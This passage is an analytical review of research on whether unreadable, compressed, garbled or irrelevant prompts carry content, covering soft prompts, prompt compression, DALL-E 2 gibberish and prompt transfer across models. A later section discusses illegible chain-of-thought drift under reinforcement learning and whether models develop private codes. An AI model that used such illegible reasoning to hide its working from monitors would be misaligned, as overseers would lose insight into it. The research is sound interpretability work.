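The training answers in these experiments openly displayed the behaviour, but Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested a harder case in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They told a version of Qwen2.5 to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors to make the same model produce the same numbers without that instruction. Finally, they put the soft prompt where the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) normally goes and asked the model to repeat its system prompt.

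The model often gave a generic reply such as "You are a helpful assistant". The method, SALVE, therefore samples many candidate sentences, keeps those that make the numbers more probable, and extends them. Of 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal. One described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". When asked about its favourite, the model named the animal in 88 per cent of its answers with a recovered prompt, 98 per cent with the original instruction and 4 per cent with no instruction.

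This is strong evidence of prediction, because the description was correct about questions unlike anything in the training data. But the description does not come from the vectors alone, because the search also selects sentences by how well they fit the numbers. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) turned soft prompts for finding objects in images into text that scored 12.5 on a standard measure of detection. The same procedure without the soft prompts scored 12.2, so nearly all of the result came from the procedure rather than the soft prompts.

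Hu and colleagues also ran greedy coordinate gradient on the numbers. The unreadable strings it produced made the numbers more probable than Qwen's default system prompt did, but none named the animal, and the model's preferences hardly changed. An unreadable string can thus imitate a meaningful prompt on one kind of input without sharing its other effects. The unreadable twins may have the same limitation, since Melamed and colleagues compared each twin with its original on only one request.

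### Trained words in combination

Putting "not" before a trained word should change its effect if the word contributes its content to the sentence, but not if it acts on the model the way coffee acts on a person. Hewitt and colleagues tried five of their new words, trained only in "Give me a ___ answer", in other sentences. Rewording the request lowered the average effect from 101 to 75 on the scale used above, and putting "not" before the word lowered it to 24. The unfamiliar wording alone can't explain so large a drop, so Gemma seems to combine the trained vector with "not" roughly as it would an adjective. Asking for two trained qualities at once worked only about half as well as asking for one in the original sentence.

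In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) trained new words for operations instead of styles. They started with a small model that had learned to apply named operations to strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding one to each. They then taught it two more, shifting the digits and marking which are even, by training 20 vectors to stand in for the operation's name. When a new operation was combined with one absent from that training, these vectors did better than an ordinary soft prompt of the same length placed before the whole input. The two new words also worked together, although they were trained separately.

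Accuracy depended heavily on how the words were trained. When the examples used each new operation only by itself, accuracy on pairs with an unfamiliar operation was 36 per cent for one word and 46 per cent for the other. When the examples mixed it with up to two others, accuracy rose to 85 and 72 per cent. A vector apparently comes to work like a word if it is trained in many different contexts, as real words are. An ordinary soft prompt is trained in one position, before one kind of input, and nothing in that training favours vectors that combine with anything else.

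Berthon and colleagues repeated the test in English, with trained words for two forms of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism. When prompted with these words together, Llama 3.2 wrote short texts that contained both forms. The prompts also included a definition and an example of each form, so the trained words were not the only source of content.

They also compared a real word with its definition. Several models had to infer the logical operation XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ, from three examples. Adding the name "XOR" helped more than adding a description of the operation. With the rarer XNOR, neither the name nor a description helped. By the paraphrase test, at least part of the effect of "XOR" comes from something other than what the word states, presumably the many contexts in which it appeared during pretraining.

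Descriptions of standard soft prompts can predict the prompts' effects, in some cases well, but the evidence does not yet show that the prompts work through the content described. The trained words that combine with "not" and with each other come closer to having such content, but researchers trained these, unlike standard soft prompts, to take a word's place in a sentence.

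## How far a prompt can be compressed

A zip file looks like noise, but a program can restore the original document from it word for word. Unreadable prompts might also be compressed text. The string about stars would then be "Describe the star formation process." in a form that a person can't read but a model can unpack. That would make it a message in code, like the merchant's "galosh", and the argument's second premise would be false.

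The proposal depends on what counts as compression. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer, 2026) defines it as making a prompt much shorter while keeping the information the model needs to produce an equivalent output. *LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) states the goal as a small KL divergence between the outputs of the two prompts, the same measure researchers use to find unreadable twins. By these definitions, a twin shorter than its original would count as compressed. Most of the printed twins are about as long as their originals, and Melamed and colleagues mention a length penalty only as future work.

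Here, a prompt counts as compressed only if one can recover the original content from it, or at least every answer that depends on that content. A zip file meets a stricter standard, because unzipping it restores the document itself.

### How much ten tokens can hold

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000, about the size of Pythia's, conveys at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so ten tokens convey at most 156. The less probable an output is, the more bits it takes to pick out: one for a probability of 1/2, two for 1/4, and so on. If each token of ordinary text takes 5 bits, an eight-token continuation takes 40.

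The gap between 40 and 156 bits is large enough that many ten-token strings could produce the same continuation. There are about 10⁴⁷ such strings. If each one made the model write a continuation at random, with its usual probabilities, about one in a trillion (2⁴⁰) would lead to the continuation a researcher wanted, which leaves roughly 10³⁵ suitable strings. Real models don't respond at random, but this estimate makes it unsurprising that searches found ten-token prompts for Pythia's short continuations. Since so many suitable strings could exist by chance, finding one is weak evidence of a code.

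Specifying an answer of 200 tokens would take about 1,000 bits, so a ten-token prompt couldn't pick out an arbitrary answer of that length. In practice, searches fail even on text that needs far fewer bits than the prompt can hold. Cherepanova and Zou looked for 20-token prompts, which can hold up to 299 bits. An English sentence of 25 tokens takes only about 125 bits, yet most of their searches for prompts to produce sentences of that length failed.

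The calculation doesn't count against the proposal either. At 5 bits per token, a seven-token instruction takes 35 bits, which an unreadable string can easily hold. Finding out whether the string contains the instruction requires a different kind of evidence.

### Deleting predictable words

The simplest way to compress a prompt is to delete the words that a reader could guess. LLMLingua, a program by Jiang and colleagues, uses a small language model to find them. It first drops whole worked examples if the prompt contains many. It then processes the rest in segments of 100 tokens, computes how predictable each token is from the shortened text so far, and keeps the surprising ones. The table shows how well GPT-3.5 did on two sets of problems with complete, compressed or no worked examples.

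| Task | Full prompt | Compressed prompt | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 78.9% (2,366 tokens) | 77.3% (117 tokens) | 48.8% (11 tokens) |
| BBH (harder reasoning) | 70.1% (774 tokens) | 56.9% (110 tokens) | 32.3% (16 tokens) |

At these ratios the text is hard to read. One compressed example, a math problem about repacking and selling highlighter pens, includes the line "He reanged five of boxes into of six each $3 per." When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to restore the whole example, it recovered all nine steps of the calculation, though it could have worked out missing numbers by solving the problem again. From a version compressed with a weaker model, GPT-4 recovered only seven steps, changed the highlighters to lighters and changed five boxes to six.

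GPT-3.5 solved 77 per cent of the GSM8K problems with the help of compressed prompts, but it was bad at restoring the original prompts from them. The high score isn't evidence of recovery, because no test problem depends on what Sam sold. The examples mainly show GPT-3.5 how to lay out a calculation, and the layout can survive when most of the story is removed. The compressed prompts also lost some of the originals' effects, since the models' answers tended to get shorter as compression increased.

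Another of GPT-4's restorations shows what compression can lose. The original prompt asks how many of nine objects are fruits. The answer is six, and the other three are musical instruments. LLMLingua reduced the list to "a blackberry, a a ne a a a a, many have" but kept the answer. GPT-4 then wrote a new list of six fruits, with no instruments and with an apple, a pear and a peach that weren't in the original. The compressed version is enough to answer how many fruits there are, but not to answer a question about the violin.

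Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMLingua-2*, tested whether deletion preserves content of this kind. They had GPT-4 shorten meeting transcripts by removing words, with instructions not to add, change or reorder any. They then trained a small classifier on the results to choose which words to keep. The classifier isn't given the questions that a user will ask later. GPT-3.5 answered 86.9 per cent of questions about the meetings correctly from an average of 970 tokens, and 87.8 per cent from the full 3,003. The figure was 67.5 per cent with the original LLMLingua, which kept 1,176 tokens.

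These transcripts nearly meet the stricter standard, but some details are still lost. In one passage, a city manager recommends three resolutions and names a programme for each. GPT-4's shortened version keeps "three resolutions" but names only two of the programmes, so no reader could recover the third.

### Packing an instruction into one token

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, trained a model to compress its own instructions. They inserted a "gist" token between each instruction and its input, for example between "Translate this to French" and "The cat", and prevented everything after the gist token from attending to the instruction. The model could then use the instruction only through the keys and values at the gist token's position, so it learned to store what it needed there. After the model has processed an instruction once, a user can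 keep those keys and values and discard the text.

Training covered about 105,000 tasks, and the compression also worked for new instructions. One gist token did about as well as ten. To measure the loss, Mu and colleagues had ChatGPT choose between the answers of two LLaMA-7B models, one given the compressed instruction and one given the full instruction. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean equally good answers. The gist model won 49.7 per cent of the time on new machine-written instructions and 45.8 per cent on harder ones written by people, which averaged 26 tokens. With no instruction, the win rate on the harder set was 22.2 per cent.

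They also tried replacing each instruction with the first token of its most distinctive word, such as "salary" for a request to write to one's boss about a raise. This won 24.6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than giving no instruction. A single topic word therefore can't replace an instruction, and the twins, which often keep several of the original's words, probably need more than one of those words.

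"One token" understates the size of a gist, because a gist token's keys and values across all the layers contain far more numbers than an embedding does. The gist is closer to a trained prefix than to a word. It also needn't preserve the instruction's exact wording, since training only rewards the model for following the instruction. Even when the instructions came from training and only the inputs were new, the gist model gave exactly the same answer as the uncompressed model only about half the time.

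### Regenerating a text from one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector for each passage, using the same method as for a soft prompt, until a frozen model could reproduce the passage from it. They counted a passage as reproduced if the model predicted more than 99 per cent of its tokens correctly when given the correct tokens before each one. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens. For the smallest Pythia model they tried, the limit was 80 tokens. The limit was the same for novels that might have been in the training data as for fan fiction published after October 2024, so memorization of the texts during training doesn't explain the result.

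For randomly chosen words, the limit for Llama 3.1 fell to 792 tokens, because random words are harder to predict and fewer of them fit in the vector. The amount of information hardly changed, since the vector reduced the model's uncertainty by about 4,900 bits on the novels and 4,500 on the random words. Dividing the bits by the tokens gives about 3 bits per token of a novel for Llama 3.1 and about 5 for a mid-sized Pythia, so the 5 bits assumed in the calculation for ten-token prompts are reasonable.

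The vector consists of 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 65,536 bits. It takes up more disk space than the raw text, so the method saves positions in the model's input but doesn't save storage. Petrov and colleagues built an artificial transformer that could read out any sequence from one vector, but this result shows that ordinary models can do something similar with long passages.

When Kuratov and colleagues started training from different random values, they got vectors for the same text that were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. A code book, by contrast, would list one entry, or a few related ones, for each text. Points on the straight line between two working vectors gave errors. They suspect that this lack of order would make it harder for a model to use the content when the vector serves as context, and they leave open how useful such vectors are for other tasks. A model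 can always write out the passage and then answer questions about it, but that doesn't show that it could answer them directly from the vector.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

A prompt's effect can also remain after the prompt is removed. In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) sampled a model's outputs with a prompt in place, then used LoRA to train small additions to its weights until the model gave nearly the same distribution without the prompt. They minimized a KL divergence from the prompted model, as in the search for twins.

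In one trial, the researchers baked two news items from August 2024 into Llama 3, about the arrest of Telegram founder Pavel Durov in France and his release on bail. The model had finished training before these events. It answered 5 per cent of 20 questions about them correctly with no prompt, 80 per cent with both items in the prompt, and 77.5 per cent after baking. In another trial, they baked in a headline about a typhoon in Japan and asked whether it would be smart to go out there without an umbrella. The model mentioned the typhoon and advised taking an umbrella or staying indoors.

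The trial with Durov is small, with one story and questions that the researchers wrote themselves. It shows recovery only to the extent that those questions differ from the ones used in training. Still, the umbrella answer depends on something the headline implies but doesn't state. A person can't read the compressed prompt, but it keeps enough of the content for the model to use.

### Fitting a prompt to outputs

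Deleting words from a prompt leaves some of the original text in place, and a model can reproduce the original text from a trained vector. A search for an equivalent prompt uses only answers sampled from the original, so the new prompt can pick up only the content that appears in those answers.

A model that replies with just the number would answer "35" to both "What is 7 times 5?" and "What is 40 minus 5?". A search for a twin would therefore receive the same data in both cases. If the user then asked what the answer would be with 6 in place of 5, the first prompt would lead to 42 and the second to 34, but a string found from "35" alone could not reliably lead to the right answer in both cases.

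It is therefore more accurate to call a searched prompt a compressed form of the outputs. Melamed and colleagues suggest fitting a prompt to a collection of documents to help a model compress them. The prompts for Pythia compress poorly, since they use ten tokens to produce an average of 8.4.

A long answer reveals more of the original prompt than "35" does. A list of two ways to aerate soil, for example, shows both the topic and the number, and the twin for that prompt contains both. Matching outputs can also preserve much content when they cover many different questions, as they can in baking, but the search for a twin uses only one request.

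### A test with new questions

To check the proposal's prediction, researchers could start with a prompt that contains details its usual answers don't reveal, such as "I'm a violinist from Leeds. Suggest three vegetarian dinners." They would search for an unreadable string that leads to the same kind of dinner suggestions, discarding any sampled answer that mentions Leeds or violins. Then they would put the string in the user's turn and ask new questions, such as where the user lives or what the user does for a living.

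The model should answer these questions about as well with the string as with the original prompt if the string is a compressed version of it, and no better than with no prompt if the string only fits the outputs. Questions about the number of dinners, or whether they contain meat, would serve as a check, because the answers used in the search reveal those details. A readable sentence that GPT-4 reconstructed from the same answers would show how much anyone could recover from the outputs alone.

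Hu and colleagues came close to running this test with their number sequences. Their readable prompts usually named the model's favourite animal, so the numbers contained that information. Their unreadable strings made the numbers more probable but hardly changed the model's favourite animal, so the strings had failed to preserve the information.

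## Whether unreadable prompts belong to a language of the model's own

The unreadable twins found on Vicuna also work, to varying degrees, on other models, so they may be messages in a code that language models share but people can't read. Ten tokens are enough for a short instruction in such a code. If the code exists, the argument's second premise is false, and unreadable prompts are evidence that prompts do work as messages.

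### What a language needs

A nonsense password opens the door every time, but it isn't a word in the guard's language. A language needs more than strings with reliable effects:

1. Stable meaning. A word keeps roughly the same meaning in new sentences and for new purposes, whereas the password does nothing away from the door.
2. Parts that combine. Someone who has learned "red box" and "blue cup" understands "red cup" on first hearing it.
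3. More than one user. A string that affects only one model may exploit a quirk of that model's parameters.
4. Use in both directions. People who understand a word can also say it and explain it in other words. A dog that obeys "sit" can do neither.

All four tests are matters of degree. For the language to be the model's own, its meanings must also come from outside human languages. A tourist who asks "Where station train please?" passes all four tests, but he is speaking broken English rather than a language of his own.

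### The gibberish in DALL-E 2's pictures

The best-known claim that unreadable prompts belong to a model's own language concerns DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that generates images from captions. When asked to include writing in an image, DALL-E 2 often draws gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked for an image of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. They then used the gibberish from the picture as new captions. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Daras and Dimakis suggest that the farmers were discussing birds that interfere with their vegetables. An interpretation this flexible could have fitted many other results, such as tractors or rain.

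DALL-E 2 kept producing birds for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" when the prompt asked for different styles, such as a cartoon, though it sometimes produced flying insects. A second string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced bugs or pests in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. Joining the two strings with the word "eating" produced some images of birds eating bugs. DALL-E 2 also drew the strings itself, which hints that it can both produce and respond to them, whereas strings from a search program serve only as input.

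Daras and Dimakis report that some of the gibberish led to random images and that finding strings that worked reliably took a lot of experimentation. They give no count of the failures, so it is hard to judge how far the successes exceed chance. They guess that the strings work because CLIP, the network that turns DALL-E 2's captions into vectors, happens to give "Apoploe vesrreaitais" a vector close to the one for "bird".

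Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offers a more ordinary explanation. CLIP's tokenizer splits words into pieces, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" shares tokens with the beginnings of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families, the swifts and the weavers. Millière presents this as a possible and perhaps partial cause. A direct test would keep the shared tokens, change the rest of the string, and check whether the images still show birds.

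Millière did show that the same principle can be used to create new strings for a chosen subject. "Uccoisegeljaros" combines parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds (*uccelli*, *oiseaux*, *Vögel* and *pájaros*), and DALL-E 2 responds to it with images of birds. This is better evidence than a string found by trial and error, because he could predict its effect. Other invented words contain no parts of real ones and only resemble a type of word. "Woldenbüchel" looks like a German or Austrian place name, and it produces views of a village in that region.

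Some of these words also work on DALL-E mini, which has different training data and a different tokenizer, but others have a different effect. "Farpapmaripterling" gives butterflies in DALL-E 2 and mushrooms in DALL-E mini. "Voiscellpajaraux", another mixture of words for birds, gives houses in DALL-E mini. Millière suggests that the model may have produced French-looking architecture because the string looks French. If the two models shared a code, the same string shouldn't produce birds in one and houses in the other. The difference is easier to explain if both models rely on cues from human languages but weight them differently.

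Millière also had some success putting his words into sentences, such as "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling", where the two nonsense words stand for a lizard and a butterfly. But the grammar there is English, as it was in the caption about birds eating bugs, and neither experiment found any grammar in the gibberish itself.

Perfectly stable meaning is an unfair standard for these strings, because DALL-E 2 doesn't interpret ordinary English that consistently either. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* that the model draws both senses of an ambiguous noun in the same picture and sometimes uses one word to describe two different objects.

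### Translating questions into "BERTese"

If a model had its own dialect, a program might learn to translate into it. In *BERTese*, Haviv, Berant and Globerson (2021) trained a program to rewrite questions for BERT. The rewriter, also based on BERT, can replace any token in a fill-in-the-blank sentence with another, and a second, frozen BERT then fills the blank. Training rewards rewrites that lead to the correct answer. It also keeps each output vector close to the embedding of a real token and ensures that the sentence still has exactly one blank.

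On the fact-retrieval test from the AutoPrompt experiments, the rewriter raised BERT's score from 31.1 to 38.3 per cent. A single paraphrase found by Jiang and colleagues' method scored 34.1. Most of the rewrites that Haviv and colleagues print are plain English with one small change, such as "was" to "is", "a" to "the", "airfield" to "airport", or "yahoo!" to "yahoo". The oddest replaces the first syllable of a pianist's name with a separator token.

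"BERTese" is therefore slightly altered English. The rewriter starts out copying its input and can only swap one token for another, so it would probably stay close to English and miss a very different code even if BERT had one. Some of the gain may also come from the training facts rather than the wording. BERT reached 36 per cent when Haviv and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same facts and left the questions unchanged.

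### Garbled passages that models can restore

A code should be translatable. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues searched for garbled text that two chat models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could turn back into the original. The search works as follows:

1. Shuffle the words of the original and insert some exclamation marks.
2. For each model, use the gradient to list promising replacements at every position.
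3. Make many candidates that each differ by one token, and turn them back into plain text, so that each model can cut them up with its own tokenizer.
4. Keep the candidate that makes the original most probable, adding up the log probabilities from both models, and repeat.

One original was "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its garbled version begins "Each and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do" and also contains "seastar collected", "5", "14" and "starfish with", among brackets and bits of code. When asked to translate garbled versions, models restored the exact original for 56 per cent of a set of short facts and 66 per cent of a set of maths problems.

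Duan and colleagues then asked ordinary English questions about the garbled passages. The facts were about companies and people that GPT-3.5 had made up, so no model could already know the answers. The maths problems were 100 easy ones from GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Shuffled" is the starting point of the search, before any optimization.

| Model | Facts, shuffled | Facts, garbled | Maths, original | Maths, shuffled | Maths, garbled |
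|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in search) | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in search) | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

Every model did better with the garbled text than with the shuffled text, although the shuffled text contains all of the original words. So the search does more than preserve keywords. It probably restores some clues about which words belong together, such as a number and the thing it counts. The effect also doesn't depend on training to answer requests. Given eight worked examples in plain English, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B solved 38 and 42 per cent of the garbled problems.

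But Llama-3-70B and the two GPT models, which were not used in the search, did better on the garbled maths problems than the two models that were. We would expect this if the task draws on a general ability to repair damaged text, since stronger models are better at that. A person can also recover much of the problem about Carly, especially if they know that starfish usually have five arms.

Duan and colleagues argue against a simple keyword account by testing passages cut down to their most influential tokens. With 70 per cent of the tokens left, Llama-3-70B solved only 24 per cent of the problems, compared with 75 per cent for the garbled versions. In the printed example, however, the cut removed the number 14, which is needed to work out the number of arms. The garbled version kept all three numbers, so the comparison partly measures how much information each method removed.

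Their analysis of Llama-3-8B's internal states fits the repair account. When they removed tokens one at a time, removing those that also occur in the original passage mostly had the largest effect on the model's final state, while removing most of the others had little. They also added the question word by word to the garbled and original passages, and the model's internal states for the two became much more alike at the relevant words of the question. They conclude that the model uses the question to work out how the keywords are arranged, and that the garbled strings may behave differently in another context. That would count against the strings having a stable meaning, though the states for any two passages would become somewhat more alike once both end in the same question.

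Duan and colleagues report among their paper's limitations that the results were much worse when they barred the original tokens from the search and started without them. This suggests that the prompts do not belong to a private vocabulary, which would not need the English words. Duan and colleagues suspect that the search was too weak to find a code without those words, and they may be right, but the prompts it did find were damaged English.

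### Training on garbled instructions

If garbled strings carry content, a model should be able to learn from them. Duan and colleagues took 1,000 instruction-answer pairs, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and then garbled them, leaving the answers in normal English. They trained three base models on these pairs and compared them with copies trained on the readable instructions. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the models trained on garbled instructions won 47 to 52 per cent of them, so both kinds of training worked about equally well.

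Much of what the models learned probably came from the readable answers. On a separate set of benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B averaged 60.5 per cent after either kind of training and 58.2 when the instructions were left empty. The instructions mattered more for Llama-3-70B, which averaged 74.8 per cent with garbled instructions and 63.1 with empty ones. The larger model therefore got something useful from the garbled text, but this doesn't show that it learned a language.

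Another experiment, by Duan and colleagues, is more relevant to a shared code. They garbled part of GSM8K's training and test sets and trained four models on different versions. On the garbled test problems, the models averaged 31.8 per cent after training on garbled problems, 20.6 after training on readable ones and 14.5 after training with no problem text. Garbled strings therefore have regularities that a model can learn from some examples and use on others. The models may have learned regular meanings for the odd tokens, or just learned to ignore them. One could test this by replacing the odd tokens in the test problems with different noise and checking whether training on garbled problems still helps.

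### Why some strings work on several models

The main reason to suspect that models share a code is that some unreadable prompts work on more than one model. But this may happen because the models were trained on some of the same text, which is probably why "absolutely" transfers. If so, the strings that transfer best should contain more ordinary words than those that transfer poorly.

In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023), Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues tested whether prompts found on one model work on others. They used AutoPrompt to find five-token prompts for 41 kinds of fact and tried them on 15 models. Prompts found on BERT-base scored 50.1 per cent there and 47.0 on BERT-large, but 32.3 on T5-large and 4.7 on the smallest GPT-2. Their average over all 15 models was 26.9 per cent, about the same as always giving the most common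 answer for each kind of fact. That was higher than the 22.0 per cent average for hand-written English prompts, but a score this low is little evidence of a common language.

To improve transfer, the researchers had one model propose tokens and another choose among them. With BERT-base proposing and T5-large choosing, the average rose to 29.5 per cent. These prompts scored 44.5 on T5-large, compared with 42.0 for prompts found on T5-large alone. The share of real English words in the prompts rose from 81.7 per cent with BERT-base alone to 86.0 with the pair. One reason may be that models split text into tokens differently. The second model can break a fusion such as "slalomgraphers" into different pieces, but it is more likely to keep a common word whole.

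Prompts with more English words do not always transfer better. Prompts from BERT-base and GPT-2-medium together contained even more real words, 88.6 per cent, but transferred no better than those from BERT-base alone. Rakotonirina and colleagues also expected the prompts that transfer best to be closest in meaning to the hand-written ones, but found the opposite when they compared prompts from BERT-base with those from the BERT–T5 pair. They warn that none of the differences they measured necessarily causes better transfer. The prompts may work across models more through scattered associations with English words than by paraphrasing the question.

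Testing a string on a model trained on other text could help show whether it works across models because of shared training text or a shared code. If a string found on an English model also steered a model trained only on Finnish, and contained no names or other material common to both languages, English associations couldn't explain the effect. Rakotonirina and colleagues couldn't run this test because all their models were trained on English text.

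### Illegible text in models' reasoning

A search program writes the garbled prompts, so they don't show whether a model would use a language of its own. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, do produce strange text themselves. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints a passage of GPT-5's working, from tests by the evaluation organization METR, that includes "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours*, an online post about such text, reports that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is a more efficient code, since repeating a word would serve no purpose in an efficient code.

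The usual explanation is that training does not reward these models for staying readable. Reinforcement learning often rewards only a correct final answer, whatever the working looks like. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the KL divergence between human writing and the model's output. They prove that this kind of training puts no limit on the drift, whereas training on a fixed set of example solutions does.

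They also prove that any cap on drift caps the expected reward. The proof allows a high-performing model's working to stay readable, because the drift can come entirely from the answers. As a model becomes certain of the right answer, it gives almost no probability to the wrong answers that people sometimes give, and the divergence grows without limit even if the working is in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but argue that such drift would still change what the working means.

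Their experiments bear more directly on whether models share a code. They trained each of several small base models on GSM8K five times with reinforcement learning and five times on written solutions. They then cut each trained model's reasoning short, hid the problem, and asked other models to guess the answer it had gone on to give. For Llama and Gemma, the other models guessed worse when the reasoning came from reinforcement learning than when it came from training on written solutions. The training method made almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems.

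Among runs trained from the same starting model on the same problems, the Llama and Gemma runs that used reinforcement learning were still worse at following one another's text than the runs trained on written solutions. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifts in its own direction. If so, each run develops something closer to a private habit than a common language. But the runs trained on written solutions had all learned to imitate the same text, which makes them easy for one another to follow. The drift was also much milder in these models, which have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, than in the passage from GPT-5.

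In simpler settings, machines have invented codes with combinable parts. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2018 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which small networks with no initial language developed such a code from abstract symbols, because they had to understand each other to reach their goals. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) put similar pressure on a reasoning model by letting a second, frozen model take over the reasoning at word boundaries. The trained model's token choices then stayed closer to the frozen model's than under ordinary reinforcement learning. Prompt searches and ordinary training on final answers involve no such partner, so there is little pressure to produce a code that others can use.

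### Whether the illegible parts help

Illegible working could still be a private shorthand that only the model uses, if it helps the model reach its answer. Sullivan and Koller checked that their models use their working as a whole, but did not check the strange parts separately. They also cite DeepSeek's finding that R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese, performed worse when training penalized the mixing. The mixing may have been useful, or the extra goal may have made training harder.

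Nonsense can also accompany good answers without contributing to them. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that models trained on maths in several ways reached high accuracy while producing nonsensical tokens, especially when the tokens were sampled more randomly. A model trained on its own random errors may learn to carry on despite them, much as the models that solved the garbled problems had to ignore stray brackets.

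Even tokens that help a model need not mean what they seem to mean. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports training transformers from scratch on problems with formal solutions. Some models learned from correct intermediate steps, and others from steps unrelated to the problem. Both groups did about equally well, and the second did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. In these experiments, intermediate steps could improve answers without stating anything relevant to the problem. The tokens acted as conditions, but the models had never learned a human language, so the result may not apply to o3 or GPT-5.

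A more direct experiment would edit only the illegible stretches. If deleting them makes the answers worse but inserting any nonsense of the same length restores performance, the stretches provide extra computation but no content. If the exact tokens matter, and moving a stretch from the model's reasoning on one problem into its reasoning on another predictably changes the second answer, the stretches carry content that the model uses.

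### How the cases score

The table compares the cases by the four criteria and by where the meanings seem to come from.

| Case | Stable meaning | Parts combine | More than one user | Both directions | Source of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2's gibberish | Partly | Only with English grammar | Not tested | Partly, since the model drew it | Perhaps Latin bird names |
| BERTese | Yes, as English | Yes, as English | Not tested | No, a separate program writes it | English |
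| Garbled passages | Partly | Some sign of it | Yes | Models restore it but don't write it | Mostly the original words |
| AutoPrompt's fact prompts | No, each serves one kind of fact | Order matters, but no rule is known | Weakly | No | Partly English |
| Illegible reasoning | Unknown | Unknown | Poorly, in small models | Models write it, translation untested | Unknown |

The cases that come closest to a language rely on human words. So do the traces of compositionality in Pythia's prompts, where "Phoenix" leads to Arizona, and the machine-only synonym "lack". Sullivan and Koller also mention work from 2026 in which models, when asked, compressed text into a form that models can read but people can't. This comes closer to a language that models both write and read, although the compressed text may still get its meaning from the words it abbreviates.

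Researchers could look for a code not derived from human languages by searching for strings that stand for a few animals and actions, excluding every token that resembles a relevant word in any language. They would keep only strings that work in many different sentences, then combine them in new ways. If the strings formed a code, researchers could predict that swapping two of them would turn a dog chasing a cat into a cat chasing a dog. The evidence would be even stronger if models trained on unrelated text responded to the strings in the same way and could produce them when asked.

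If the strings were pure conditioning, each would work only in the position and for the task it was found for, and parts of strings found by independent searches for the same effect couldn't be swapped. If no string worked once the human words were removed, the strings would be damaged human language. Duan and colleagues' trial without the original tokens suggests that this is true of their passages. Those passages carry messages, so they are counterexamples to the second premise even though they involve no private language.

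## Readable prompts that have nothing to do with the task

Even if unreadable strings work without content, they may work in an unusual way that normal sentences don't. This objection is weaker against irrelevant prompts, which are written in ordinary language but state nothing that can help with the task. If an irrelevant prompt still helps as much as a clear instruction, then perhaps the instruction's content isn't what helps either, as the argument's third premise implies.

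This inference holds only if the sentence neither states nor implies anything relevant to the task, and if the model doesn't learn the task from somewhere else, such as solved examples.

### Soup stock in place of an instruction

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for deciding whether one text implies another. Some joined the two texts with a suitable question, such as "Are we justified in saying that". Some had a misleading question, such as whether the text is sports news. Others had an irrelevant sentence: "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." The last group, the null templates, added no words.

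They trained several models on 4 to 256 labelled examples in each template, and put 16 examples in GPT-3's prompt. The models learned about as fast with irrelevant sentences as with proper instructions. The models did far worse overall with null templates, which add no text to the input, so they weren't ignoring the added text.

But the labelled examples show what the task is, whatever the template contains. A person who saw 32 solved pairs, each with a remark about soup stock, might also work out what to do. Testing without examples gives a cleaner comparison, though most of the models then scored barely above chance. The exception was T0, a family of instruction-tuned models. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did no better with instructions than with irrelevant sentences, but the 11-billion-parameter version did significantly better, as did T0++, a model of the same size trained on more datasets.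 Only T0++ did significantly better with instructions than with every other kind of template.

Even T0++ did well with some bad templates. It scored 78 per cent when the question between the texts was "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. If it had judged grammar, it would have scored 52.7 per cent. It scored 72 per cent with a remark about the inflections of Middle English. The layout may explain part of this, since two texts side by side, followed by a choice between "yes" and "no", already suggest a comparison. After 32 examples, ALBERT, the smallest model, did nearly as well with one null template that put the blank between the two texts as it did with an average instruction.

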